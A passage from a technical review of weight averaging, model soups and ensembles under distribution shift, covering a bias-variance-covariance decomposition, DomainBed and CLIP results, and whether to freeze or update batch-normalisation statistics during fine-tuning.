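Bias is the error of the mean prediction over all possible runs, so averaging cannot reduce it. Averaging divides the variance by $M$ but adds a covariance term, which is large when the networks tend to err in the same direction. The last term, locality, is the expected square of the largest distance between a network and the average.

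The next table works through three cases with invented numbers, leaving out the locality term.

| Invented case | Bias² | Variance | Covariance | Error of one network | Error of an average of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks make different mistakes | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.140 | 0.074 |
| Networks make similar mistakes | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.140 | 0.131 |
| Bias dominates | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.140 | 0.133 |

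For the top row, the error after averaging is 0.04 + 0.10/20 + (19/20) × 0.03 = 0.0735. Averaging nearly halves the error in this row but lowers it by only about 5% when bias dominates, even though the networks' diversity relative to their variance is the same in both cases.

Adding networks brings diminishing returns. In the top row, five networks would lower the error to 0.084, but no number of them could bring it below 0.07, the sum of the squared bias and the covariance. The DomainBed results for DiWA, which averages separate fine-tuning runs, follow a similar pattern. Averaging five runs gained 1.5 points over the best single network, but going from 5 runs to 20 added only 0.5, and from 20 to 60 another 0.4.

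Covariance cannot exceed variance, so apart from the locality term, the average is at least as good in expectation as a typical member, though it can still be worse than the best one. The locality term also limits how much diversity a developer can introduce, because training runs that differ more tend to produce weights that are further apart.

The formula assumes that all the networks come from the same distribution of training procedures. Snapshots from one run seem to violate this because later ones have had more training. Ramé and colleagues restore the assumption by numbering the snapshots in random order, which leaves their average unchanged. The snapshots still share their hyperparameters, data order and most of their training steps, so their covariance is high.

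Runs that differ only in their random seed may also have high covariance. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) averaged encoders fine-tuned with the same recipe but different seeds. Averaged pairs gained 0.4 points over the mean of their members, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.9, and a soup of four gained 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 1.3. The test had only 743 items, so it could easily have missed a gain of half a point. Averaging seeds clearly helped in the CLIP experiment of Jang and colleagues, where averaging 50 runs gained about 2.5 points under shift.

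### Which shifts raise which term

Ramé and colleagues link bias to correlation shift. They assume that labels contain no noise and that $\bar f$ is almost exactly right on the source domain, which is plausible for a large network with plenty of representative data. Let $f_S$ and $f_T$ be the correct labelling functions on the source and target. The expected squared bias on the target is then approximately

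$$\int_{\text{shared inputs}} (f_T(x)-f_S(x))^2\,p_T(x)\,dx \;+\; \int_{\text{new inputs}} (f_T(x)-\bar f(x))^2\,p_T(x)\,dx .$$

The integral over shared inputs measures correlation shift, because it is zero unless the correct label for a given input has changed. The integral over new inputs measures support mismatch. Adding more networks reduces neither integral. The assumption about the source domain fits DiWA better than it fits the simple moving average, because DiWA takes each run's best checkpoint on validation data, while the moving average includes weights from only 100 steps into training.

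The link between variance and covariate shift needs stronger assumptions. Ramé and colleagues treat the network as being in the kernel regime, where a very wide network behaves like a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from the similarity $K(x,x')$ between inputs. The initial weights fix this similarity function. If every training input $x_i$ has the same self-similarity $\lambda$ and different training inputs are nearly unrelated, the variance of the prediction is approximately

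$$\text{var}(x) \approx K(x,x) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i K(x,x_i)^2 .$$

For example, with a single training image and self-similarities of 1, the variance is 0.19 at a test image whose similarity to the training image is 0.9, and 0.91 at one whose similarity is 0.3. The further the target inputs are from the training data, the less the training data constrain the predictions. The formula does not include labels, so changing only the labels does not affect the variance.

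Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 changes its features, so the kernel regime is at best a rough model of the DomainBed experiments. The assumption that training images are nearly unrelated is also doubtful for a dataset with many similar pictures per class, although Ramé and colleagues sketch a way to relax it. Finally, the gain from averaging depends on the difference between variance and covariance, but the theorem shows only that variance grows with the shift. Experiments are needed to test whether the networks' predictions also differ more from one another.

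### Diversity on OfficeHome

Ramé and colleagues tested the theory on OfficeHome, where new styles account for most of the shift. They trained networks on clipart, product pictures and photos, and tested averages of two to nine of them on art. They measured diversity as the ratio of different errors to simultaneous errors for each pair of networks. A high ratio means the networks seldom fail on the same images.

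Averaging more diverse networks produced a larger gain in accuracy over the mean of the individual networks. The gain per unit of diversity also rose with the number of networks $M$, as expected from the factor $(M-1)/M$ that multiplies the covariance. Networks from separate runs were more diverse than snapshots from one run. When Ramé and colleagues added networks one at a time in order of validation accuracy, up to 60, the two kinds of average were equally accurate at first, but the average of networks from separate runs gradually became more accurate. Results were similar with a second, feature-based measure of diversity and on the art domain of PACS.

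These are correlations, but in another experiment Ramé and colleagues changed the source of diversity directly. They compared weight averages with ensembles of the same networks, first under DiWA's usual conditions and then with one condition relaxed. The table gives accuracy on art in per cent.

| Initial classifier | Hyperparameter range | Weight average of 20 | Ensemble of 20 | Weight average of 60 | Ensemble of 60 |
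|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shared | mild | 67.3 | 66.1 | 67.7 | 66.5 |
| different | mild | 65.0 | 67.5 | 65.9 | 68.5 |
| shared | extreme | 56.6 | 64.3 | 59.5 | 64.7 |

Different initial classifiers raised the accuracy of the 20-network ensemble by 1.4 points because they added diversity, but lowered that of the weight average by 2.3 because the networks' weights were too far apart. Extreme hyperparameters produced poor individual networks, which lowered the accuracy of the weight average by 10.7 points and that of the ensemble by only 1.8. These results support both the covariance term and the locality term. Weight averaging does give up some accuracy, since the best score in the table belongs to an ensemble of 60 networks, but that ensemble would take a lot of compute to run.

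Locality fails completely in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), where averaging the weights of an ensemble's members produced a network that did worse than a single model. The paper takes this as evidence that the members lie in different regions of weight space. Such an ensemble can still be reduced to one network by distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the ensemble. *Pre-training under infinite compute* used distillation because averaging separately pretrained language models had failed.

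### The failure on Colored MNIST

If bias dominates under correlation shift, averaging should not help when a misleading cue reverses. Ramé and colleagues tested this on a version of Colored MNIST with two labels and three domains. The correlation between colour and label is +90%, +80% and −90% in the three domains. The first three columns below give the accuracy on each domain after training on the other two. The last column is also for the −90% domain, but with model selection on target data.

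| Method | +90% | +80% | −90% | Mean | −90%, oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.5 | 73.3 | 10.3 | 51.7 | 21.5 |
| Average along one run | 68.9 | 71.8 | 10.0 | 50.3 | 10.2 |
| Ensemble of 20 | 71.0 | 72.9 | 9.9 | 51.3 | 9.9 |
| DiWA, all 20 runs | 69.1 | 72.6 | 10.6 | 50.8 | 10.6 |
| DiWA, all 60 runs | 69.3 | 72.3 | 10.3 | 50.6 | 10.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 72.5 | 73.3 | 10.2 | 52.0 | 58.5 |

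In the −90% domain, colour points to the wrong label in about nine images out of ten, so a network that relied on colour alone would score about 10%. All the methods scored close to that with ordinary selection. Every run had learned the colour cue, and combining the runs preserved it.

The ensemble failed as badly as weight averaging in the −90% domain. Ensembling doesn't require the networks' weights to be close together, so distance between the weights probably doesn't explain that failure. But these small networks had no pretraining to keep their weights close, which may explain why weight averaging also lost about 2 points in the +90% domain, where the ensemble lost only 0.5.

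Ramé and colleagues recommend invariance-based methods for correlation shift. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), for example, is designed to find features whose relation to the label is the same in every source domain. However, its score of 58.5% depends on oracle selection, which uses labelled target data. With source validation, IRM did no better than ERM in the −90% domain, so it helps only developers who have some labelled target data.

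### Where soups and ensembles differ

Wortsman and colleagues took the comparison with ensembles a step further by approximating the difference in loss. For two networks mixed with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, they derived

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{soup}}_\alpha-\mathcal{L}^{\text{ens}}_\alpha \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2}{d\alpha^2}\mathcal{L}^{\text{soup}}_\alpha+\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{Y}\big[\Delta f_Y(x)\big]\right).$$

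Here $\Delta f_Y(x)$ is the difference between the two networks' scores for class $Y$, and the variance is over classes drawn with the soup's predicted probabilities. The constant $\beta$ rescales the scores to calibrate the soup's confidence. The approximation assumes that the scores change almost linearly between the two networks.

The curvature term favours the soup if the loss is convex along the line, with a dip between the two networks. This advantage disappears if the loss is completely flat along the line, so flatness there makes a soup more like an ensemble but not better than one.

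The variance term always favours the ensemble. It is small if the two networks give similar scores or if the soup is confident. Suppose there are two classes and the networks' scores differ by +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The variance is 1 if the soup gives each class a probability of 50%, but only 0.04 if it gives one class 99%.

Wortsman and colleagues checked the approximation on fine-tuned CLIP networks. It correlated strongly with the true difference in loss and usually had the right sign when they excluded networks trained at the very high learning rate of 0.0001.

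The measured accuracies only partly fit the ensemble explanation. If a soup works because it approximates an ensemble, the ensemble should be at least as accurate as the soup. It mostly is on ImageNet, but the soup tends to be more accurate under shift. Each pair of figures below gives accuracy on ImageNet, then mean accuracy over the five natural shifts.

| Networks | Selection | Soup (%) | Ensemble (%) |
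|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G | greedy | 90.94 / 85.02 | 90.93 / 84.33 |
| BASIC-L | greedy | 90.98 / 86.40 | 91.02 / 86.20 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | greedy | 81.03 / 50.75 | 81.90 / 49.44 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | all 72 | 79.97 / 51.45 | 81.19 / 50.77 |

The greedy rows may not compare the same networks, because each method selects its own. In the last row, which avoids this problem, the soup was 1.2 points less accurate than the ensemble on ImageNet but 0.7 points more accurate under distribution shift. Random pairs of CLIP networks showed the same pattern.

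Soups often, but not always, beat ensembles under distribution shift. On DomainBed, DiWA beat an ensemble of the same networks by 0.4 points with 20 runs that started from a linear probe, but the ensemble led by 0.3 points when the classifier was randomly initialised.

The loss approximation is compatible with these results, since the curvature along the line can be larger on shifted data than on ImageNet. But it does not predict them, because we would have to measure the curvature and the variance term on the shifted data to know which is larger. *Leveraging Model Soups to Classify Intangible Cultural Heritage Images* (2026) attributes the advantage of soups over averaged predictions to reduced variance from a diverse set of checkpoints. Reduced variance cannot fully explain this advantage, because averaging the predictions of the same checkpoints also reduces variance.

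Soups and ensembles also differ in calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. If a network is well calibrated, about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 20 CLIP networks that differed only in their random seed. Both the soup and the ensemble were more accurate than the single networks, but only the ensemble was better calibrated. A soup can therefore closely resemble an ensemble in the classes it predicts and still be a poor substitute where confidence matters, for example when an ecologist uses confidence to decide which camera-trap pictures to check by hand.

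*On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) approaches soups through optimisation. It treats the plain average as a special case of a broader procedure, "amortized model ensembling", without its adaptive part. This differs from the view behind SWA, in which the average estimates the centre of a Gaussian distribution of weights.

### Diverse spurious features

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation that also addresses the puzzle. Lin and colleagues distinguish invariant features, which indicate the label in every domain, from spurious ones, whose relation to the label can change between domains. According to most theory, a network should learn only the invariant features. They argue that a network can also become more robust by using many different spurious features, because each then has less influence.

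On all five shifted ImageNet sets, the WiSE-FT network, which interpolates between the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned CLIP networks, correctly classified a substantial share of the images that both of those networks got wrong. Only about 0.5% of images were classified correctly by both networks but incorrectly by WiSE-FT.

Their example is a dog with brown fur standing on grass. In the training data, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. A network that uses shape and background gives the classes dog, cow and camel the scores (0.4, 0.6, 0), and one that uses shape and fur gives them (0.4, 0, 0.6). Both networks misclassify the dog, but the mean of their scores is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so the ensemble classifies it correctly. This correction requires at least three classes. With two, as in Colored MNIST, two wrong networks favour the same wrong label, so the mean of their scores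 does too.

Lin and colleagues turned the example into a model with three classes. Each feature adds one vote for a class. Invariant features always vote for the right class. Under shift, each spurious feature has a probability $p$ of losing its link to the label and voting for a random class instead. With $p=0.9$, a spurious feature votes for the right class 40% of the time and for each wrong class 30% of the time.

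Suppose a network uses two invariant and three spurious features. A wrong class wins outright if all three spurious features vote for it, which has a probability of 2 × 0.3³ = 5.4% across the two wrong classes. Ties, half of which are resolved incorrectly, raise the error rate to 13.5%. If this network is combined with another that uses two different invariant features and three different spurious ones, a wrong class must beat four reliable votes, and the error rate falls to 2.7%. In simulations, accuracy rose from 86.6% for one network to 97.4% for the combination.

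In this model, weight averaging and ensembling give different predictions only when the two networks share features. Each network consists of a feature selector followed by a classifier, and weight averaging averages both parts. A feature that both networks use counts double in the averaged selector and double again in the averaged classifier, so it has four times the influence of a feature that only one network uses. In an ensemble, it has only twice the influence.

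Weight averaging therefore does better than an ensemble if the shared features are mostly invariant. In one simulation, two networks each used 5 invariant and 20 spurious features, and they shared 4 of the invariant features but only 1 of the spurious ones. The single networks scored about 94%, the ensemble 98.9% and the weight average 99.9%.

This would explain why soups can beat ensembles under shift, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the greater overlap in invariant features is a conjecture. They tested it indirectly by combining the original CLIP model with a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. Weight averaging beat the ensemble on the shifted ImageNet sets, where both networks should have useful features in common. It did not beat the ensemble on scenes, cars, textures and food, for which fine-tuning on ImageNet should have taught the network little. The result fits the theory, but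 those datasets were also further from the fine-tuned network's training task, which could have affected the result for other reasons.

Lin and colleagues tested the value of diversity more directly with MultiColorMNIST, which has ten classes and adds 32 coloured patches to each digit. In training, the colour of each patch perfectly predicts the label. In a control dataset, all the patches have the same colour and so provide only one spurious feature. The table shows accuracy in per cent when each link between patch colour and label breaks with probability 0.8.

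| Networks in the ensemble | 32 spurious features | One spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 27.8 |
| 4 | 62.0 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 63.5 | 27.7 |
| 16 | 64.9 | 27.8 |

In the control dataset, the networks scored 28% however many were combined, which is the score that relying on colour alone would give. With 32 patches, each network had learned to use a different subset of them, and combining 16 networks added more than 15 points. All of these ensembles combine predictions. Lin and colleagues did not test weight averaging because they had no suitable pretrained network to start from.

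The experiment qualifies the claim that averaging cannot help under correlation shift. The same colours appear in training and testing, and only their relation to the label changes. This is correlation shift as Ye and colleagues define it, yet combining networks helped a great deal. In the decomposition of Ramé and colleagues, the test images would instead count largely as support mismatch, because patches that contradict each other never occur in training, and different runs can resolve the contradictions differently. In practice, the benefit of averaging depends on whether the networks rely on the same misleading cue; if they do, as on Colored MNIST, the error remains.

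### Overconfident fine-tuned networks

Errors cancel best when neither network dominates the other. Lin and colleagues found that the pretrained CLIP model was well calibrated under distribution shift, but the fine-tuned model was highly overconfident. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned model's mean confidence was above 70%, while its accuracy was 37%. In WiSE-FT, the fine-tuned network can therefore dominate even when it is wrong. On images that only one of the two networks classified correctly, the interpolated network sometimes did worse than the better of the two, for example on ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch.

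Their remedy, balanced averaging (BANG), makes the fine-tuned network less confident before interpolation. It fine-tunes with label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability from the correct class to the others, and with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. For CLIP ViT-B/16, this raised mean accuracy on the shifted sets from 63.0% to 64.9%, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 81.7% to 81.6%.

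The two techniques also improved the fine-tuned network, from 53.8% to 56.6% under shift, so the gain may not come from better-balanced confidence. To separate the two effects, Lin and colleagues divided the ordinary fine-tuned network's weights by constants before averaging, which nearly matched BANG without new training. Fine-tuning with flipped, rotated or recoloured images did not reduce the overconfidence, and it added at most 0.4 points to WiSE-FT's accuracy under shift.

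## Freezing or updating batch-normalisation statistics during fine-tuning

Most DomainBed results for weight averaging come from networks with frozen batch normalisation (BN). Cha and colleagues froze the pretrained statistics for SWAD, as did Arpit and colleagues for the simple moving average and Ramé and colleagues for averages of separate runs. They took this setting from the original DomainBed of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz.

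### What the two settings change

Frozen batch normalisation has no batch noise, and it standardises every image with means and variances from ImageNet. These may be a poor match for sketches or night-time wildlife pictures, but the other weights can adapt to the fixed statistics during fine-tuning.

One effect of updating the statistics is to add noise during training, because each image's normalisation then depends on the other images in the batch. DomainBed draws 32 images from each source domain, so three source domains give a batch of 96. If each image contributed one independent value to a channel, the standard deviation of the batch mean would be $1/\sqrt{96}\approx 0.10$ times that of the channel. The real figure is usually lower because each image contributes values from many spatial positions.

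At test time, the batch-normalisation layer uses running averages from the source domains instead of the ImageNet statistics. These averages still do not describe the target domain. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) points out that the network nevertheless normalises every domain with them.

Batch-normalisation statistics pooled across source domains may not fit any single one of them. Suppose a channel has a mean of −1 on sketches and 1 on photos, with a variance of 1 on both. An equal mixture has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. After standardisation with these pooled statistics, the sketches have a mean of −0.71 and the photos 0.71, and each has a standard deviation of 0.71.

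### The ERM++ recipe

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, measured weight averaging and BN updating within a single recipe. They considered the usual reasons for freezing BN poorly justified, and set out to build a stronger version of ordinary training. For a ResNet-50, the recipe has seven steps:

1. Start from ImageNet weights trained with AugMix, a method that teaches a network to give consistent outputs for differently distorted copies of an image.
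2. Train only the new classifier for 500 steps, which they call a warm start.
3. Train the whole network with BN in training mode.
4. From step 600, keep the plain mean of all the weights visited, as in the simple moving average.
5. After each step, pass the current batch through the averaged network to update that network's BN statistics.
6. Divide the learning rate by ten whenever performance on source validation data stops improving, and stop the third time this happens. The limit is four times the usual number of steps.
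7. Retrain with the same length and schedule on the training and validation data together, and keep the final network.

Step 5 handles the mismatch between averaged weights and old statistics. It adds a forward pass to each training step but removes the need for a separate pass at the end. Late in training, the averaged weights barely change between steps, so their running statistics should lag very little.

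The next table adds the components one at a time and gives percentage accuracy on unseen domains. BN is updated throughout.

| Recipe | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.1 | 76.9 | 67.1 | 45.2 | 44.1 | 63.7 |
| + weight averaging | 85.7 | 78.5 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 46.4 | 66.0 |
| + all source data | 87.3 | 77.4 | 71.5 | 49.8 | 46.8 | 66.5 |
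| + four times as many steps | 88.7 | 76.9 | 71.7 | 49.6 | 48.3 | 67.0 |
| + warm start | 88.8 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 67.3 |
| + length set by validation | 88.8 | 78.7 | 72.6 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 67.6 |
| + AugMix weights | 89.8 | 78.0 | 74.7 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 68.9 |

Weight averaging gained 2.3 points, more than any other component, and helped on all five datasets. ERM++'s final score of 68.9% is higher than DiWA's 68.0% and the 68.1% of SWAD combined with MIRO, a method that keeps features close to the pretrained ones. But those methods started from the standard ImageNet weights, and ERM++ scored 67.6% when it did the same, so its whole lead comes from the better pretrained network. ERM++ still needs much less computation than DiWA. Teterwak and colleagues estimate that DiWA needs 15 times as much as a shorter version of ERM++ that scored 68.4%.

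A pretrained network's ImageNet accuracy poorly predicted its accuracy on DomainBed after fine-tuning. In the shorter version of the recipe, the AugMix weights, with 79.0% on ImageNet, led to 68.4% on DomainBed. Weights from a heavily tuned training procedure had 80.4% on ImageNet but led to only 62.3% on DomainBed.

Teterwak and colleagues found that the warm start kept the network closer to its pretrained weights, with a final distance of 58.1 rather than 122.5. Without a warm start, accuracy on some TerraIncognita locations fell during training, and nobody could detect this decline without target labels.

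### Removing one component at a time

The table below starts from the full recipe and removes single components.

| Recipe | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ERM++ | 89.8 | 78.0 | 74.7 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 68.9 |
| Frozen BN | 90.1 | 78.6 | 74.7 | 49.0 | 49.9 | 68.3 |
| No warm start | 89.5 | 77.2 | 74.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 68.7 |
| Usual number of steps | 87.9 | 78.6 | 74.6 | 51.1 | 49.8 | 68.4 |
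| No retraining on all source data | 89.6 | 78.3 | 74.0 | 51.0 | 45.8 | 67.7 |
| No weight averaging | 72.3 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 48.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 |

Averaging again helps the most, adding 3.0 points. The PACS score without averaging, printed as 72.3, is probably a misprint for 82.3, since 72.3 would give a mean of 63.9, which doesn't match the reported mean. On VLCS, averaging helped the plain recipe but lowered the full recipe's score by 1.8 points.

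The 5.0-point loss on DomainNet without retraining is also odd, because something other than the amount of data probably caused most of it. Adding the validation data to the simpler recipe gained only 0.4 points there, and ERM++ with SWAD's averaging window scored 49.7% without that data.

The version published in 2025 has the same scores for the full recipe and for frozen BN. However, its step-by-step table omits the row for longer training, so the whole gain from 66.5% to 67.3% appears under the warm start. The preprint attributes 0.5 of those 0.8 points to longer training. Another table in the published version lists ERM++ at 52.9% on TerraIncognita and 79.6% on VLCS. Those are the scores of MIRO with SWAD, so they are probably a copying error.

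Teterwak and colleagues also tried averaging specialists on DomainNet. They trained one network on all the source domains, made a copy for each domain, trained each copy on that domain alone, averaged the copies and recomputed the BN statistics. The result scored 46.1%, above the 44.1% for ERM but below the 48.0% for averaging along a single run, which it beat only on infographics (27.2% against 24.0%). They suggest that each domain has too little data to train a good specialist. The method also averages just five networks, and only once, whereas DART averages its specialists repeatedly during training.

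### Reading the batch-normalisation result

Freezing BN lowers the average score by about 0.4 points rather than the apparent 0.6, because the five scores in the frozen row average 68.5%. Scores fell on only two datasets, by 2.2 points on TerraIncognita and 0.9 on DomainNet. They were unchanged on OfficeHome and rose by 0.3 on PACS and 0.6 on VLCS. The frozen row has no error bars, but the standard errors for the full recipe are at most 0.3, so the PACS difference could easily be chance, while the TerraIncognita difference probably isn't.

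The preprint also reports results on satellite images from WILDS-FMoW, with each of five regions in turn as the unseen domain. Mean accuracy was 48.1% with updated BN and 47.0% with frozen BN. Updating raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.9 points in four regions and lowered it by 0.4 points in the fifth.

In that preprint, Teterwak and colleagues conclude that updated BN regularises the network "by randomizing shifting and scaling of features". Their most direct evidence is a training curve for DomainNet's painting domain. The network learned faster at first with frozen BN but then overfitted, which did not happen with updated BN. This fits the regularisation account, but the curve covers only one domain of one dataset.

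The pattern across datasets fits the regularisation explanation less well. A regulariser should help most when data are scarce, but updating BN helped on the three largest of the six datasets and not on the three smallest. VLCS, which Teterwak and colleagues describe as prone to overfitting, did better with frozen BN. The amount of noise does not explain the pattern either, because TerraIncognita, PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome all used the same batch size.

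Better-fitting statistics are another possible explanation. Satellite images and camera-trap pictures, which are black and white at night, look little like ImageNet images, so replacing the ImageNet statistics could help there even without noise. VLCS consists entirely of ordinary photos, which the ImageNet statistics should already fit well. Fine-tuning with fixed statistics computed on the source domains could separate the two explanations, because it would remove the noise but keep the better fit. Teterwak and colleagues do not report such a test.

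Training length is a further complication because they froze BN only in the full recipe, which has a long schedule. In short runs, updating shows no clear advantage. Their plain ERM scored 63.7% with updated BN, while Cha and colleagues obtained 64.2% with frozen BN. With weight averaging, they scored 66.0% and Arpit and colleagues scored 66.5%. On TerraIncognita, their plain ERM with updated BN scored 45.2%, 2.6 points below Cha and colleagues' frozen network. Comparisons between laboratories are rough, but these suggest that updating helps mainly when training is long enough for a frozen network to overfit.

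### How batch noise can regularise

There is good reason to think that batch noise can act as a regulariser in general. Suppose a channel's standardised value $\hat x$ carries independent noise $\varepsilon$ with mean 0 and variance $v$. With squared loss, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[(y-\gamma(\hat x+\varepsilon)-\beta)^2\big]=(y-\gamma\hat x-\beta)^2+\gamma^2 v .$$

The noise therefore has the same effect as a penalty on $\gamma^2$. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization*, derived a related result for a block with one layer of weights, a BN layer and a nonlinearity. They split BN into "population normalization", which uses fixed statistics, and "gamma decay", an explicit penalty on the scale parameter. On this account, frozen BN is population normalisation without gamma decay, using statistics from ImageNet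 rather than from the fine-tuning data.

The penalty shrinks as batches grow. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) puts the best batch size at about 50 to 100, close to the range that Wu and Johnson found. DomainBed's batches of 96 are within the textbook's range, but DomainNet's five source domains give batches of 160, which is above it.

If the noise works through $\gamma$, it matters whether the frozen networks could still learn $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The preprint describes freezing the "BatchNorm parameters", which could include both. The published version describes freezing as running batch normalisation in evaluation mode, which fixes only the statistics. If the frozen runs also fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$, the comparison would partly measure the effect of training fewer parameters.

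That loss can be large. In *K for the Price of 1* (2018), a small image network learned new tasks with most of its weights fixed. The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary test data.

| What changes in fine-tuning | Flowers | Aircraft | Cars | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 80.2 | 43.3 | 51.4 | 45.0 |
| Last layer and BN statistics | 79.8 | 38.3 | 43.6 | 57.2 |
| Last layer, BN statistics, scales and shifts | 86.9 | 65.6 | 75.9 | 74.9 |

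Updating the batch-normalisation statistics alone lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks, by up to 7.8 points (on cars). Learning the scales and shifts as well raised accuracy on all four, by 7 to 32 points. The effect should be smaller when every layer is trainable, as in ERM++, because other weights can make some of the same adjustments.

### A direct comparison on PACS

Segu, Tonioni and Tombari (2020), in *Batch Normalization Embeddings for Deep Domain Generalization*, compared frozen and updated statistics without weight averaging. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 for 60 epochs with 16 images per source domain in each batch.

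| Normalisation | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated BN | 75.8 | 73.0 | 94.4 | 70.9 | 78.5 |
| Frozen BN | 75.0 | 76.8 | 92.6 | 73.9 | 79.6 |
| Separate statistics for each domain | 78.8 | 78.9 | 94.8 | 79.7 | 83.1 |

Freezing gained 1.1 points, and Segu and colleagues suggest that updated statistics may overfit the source domains. *ERM++* gives the opposite explanation, although both studies found frozen BN slightly better on PACS. The fit of the ImageNet statistics does not explain the per-domain results, because freezing helped on cartoons and sketches but hurt on photos, the domain closest to ImageNet.

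The last row is their own method, which stores separate BN statistics for each source domain instead of freezing or pooling them. The domains share the network's weights. For a test image, the method computes the means and variances of that image alone and measures their distance from each domain's stored statistics. It then runs the image through the network once per source domain and averages the predictions, giving closer domains more weight. It needs no other target images, so it still counts as domain generalisation.

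Using separate statistics for each domain only at test time gave 78.6% accuracy, almost the same as ordinary updated BN. Accuracy rose to 80.2% when Segu and colleagues also used the distance weighting in training, and to 83.1% when they also gave each domain's statistics time to settle beforehand.

### Batch normalisation and brittle features

Frozen and updated BN both standardise the signals, and there is evidence that standardisation itself can harm generalisation. Asgari Taghanaki, Gholami and colleagues (2022), in *Counterbalancing Teacher*, argue that it makes networks rely on features that vary little in the training data. Their theory concerns linear regression with more features than examples, where many sets of weights $\theta$ fit the data $X\theta=Y$ exactly. Gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights, so without normalisation it minimises $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. With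 normalisation, it instead minimises $\lVert U\theta\rVert^2$, where $U$ is a diagonal matrix of the features' standard deviations, so large weights on low-variance features add little to the quantity being minimised.

For example, suppose the target is $t$ and the two features are $0.1t$ and $t$. Without normalisation, the smallest weights that fit are about 0.1 and 0.99, so the low-variance feature supplies 1% of the prediction. With normalisation, the weights are 5 and 0.5, and each feature supplies half. If a corruption adds an error of 1 to the low-variance feature, the prediction is wrong by 0.1 without normalisation and by 5 with it. But if the high-variance feature disappeared, the normalised model would keep half of its prediction and the unnormalised model only 1%. The theory therefore predicts that normalisation does harm only when the shift affects the low-variance features.

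Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues trained networks on handwritten twos and threes, adding a red and a blue square to every three. When they removed the squares at test time, the network with batch normalisation failed badly, while the same network without it remained accurate. On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, networks without normalisation also beat those with batch, layer or instance normalisation, though they were less accurate on clean images. Since layer and instance normalisation do not use batch statistics, batch noise cannot be the only cause of the lower accuracy on corrupted images.

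One remedy is to train a copy of the network without batch normalisation (BN), freeze it as a teacher, and then train a student network with BN to match both the teacher's features and the labels. On ImageNet pictures with the background swapped for one from another image, this raised accuracy from 75.6% to 81.8%. On tissue slides from an unseen hospital, the standard BN network scored 70.3%, the network without BN 72.0% and the student 73.9%. This evidence is weak because the standard BN network's uncertainty, 6.4 points, is larger than the differences between the scores.

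These experiments compare networks with and without BN, so they do not show whether freezing it is better than updating it. By the same argument, updated BN should favour features that vary little across the source domains, while frozen BN should favour features that vary little on ImageNet. That would be a reason to freeze BN, which is consistent with the results on PACS but not with those on TerraIncognita.

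Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026), in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, found that networks with BN memorised unusual training examples substantially more than networks without it, across several datasets and architectures. This counts against the view of BN as a regulariser. From their analysis of the training steps, they attribute the difference to faster growth in the network's confidence on outliers. Batch noise may still make a network depend less on such examples, but BN also has effects that increase this dependence.

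*Key Design Choices for Double-Transfer in Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) compared 59 pretrained networks, 32 with batch normalisation (BN) and 27 with layer normalisation. For some pairs of source and target domains, fine-tuning the BN networks gave much worse results on the target than training only a classifier on fixed features. The networks with layer normalisation were more stable. The two groups also differ in other architectural ways, so normalisation may not be the only cause.

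### When to update

Freezing and updating can be used at different stages of training. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) converts a trained network into another architecture by replacing its parts and training the new parts to reproduce the old features. Recalibrating BN during the replacement harmed later performance, so the method freezes BN at that stage and recalibrates it just before training on the task. Separating freezing and recalibration in this way changed performance significantly, but the experiments did not test distribution shift.

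*Free Lunch to Meet the Gap* (2025) fine-tunes on a few labelled target images, where tuning the whole network causes catastrophic overfitting. It therefore works on the feature statistics, and the network relies more on source statistics early in training for stability. With so few images, a batch gives only a crude estimate of the target's means and variances, so the source statistics are more useful than they would be with DomainBed's batches of 96.

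## Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics on data from the new distribution

A fine-tuned network standardises target images with statistics from some other domain, whether fine-tuning freezes or updates BN. A developer who has unlabelled target images can instead recompute the statistics on those images, with the same kind of pass that follows weight averaging, without changing any weights.

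### AdaBN and its successors

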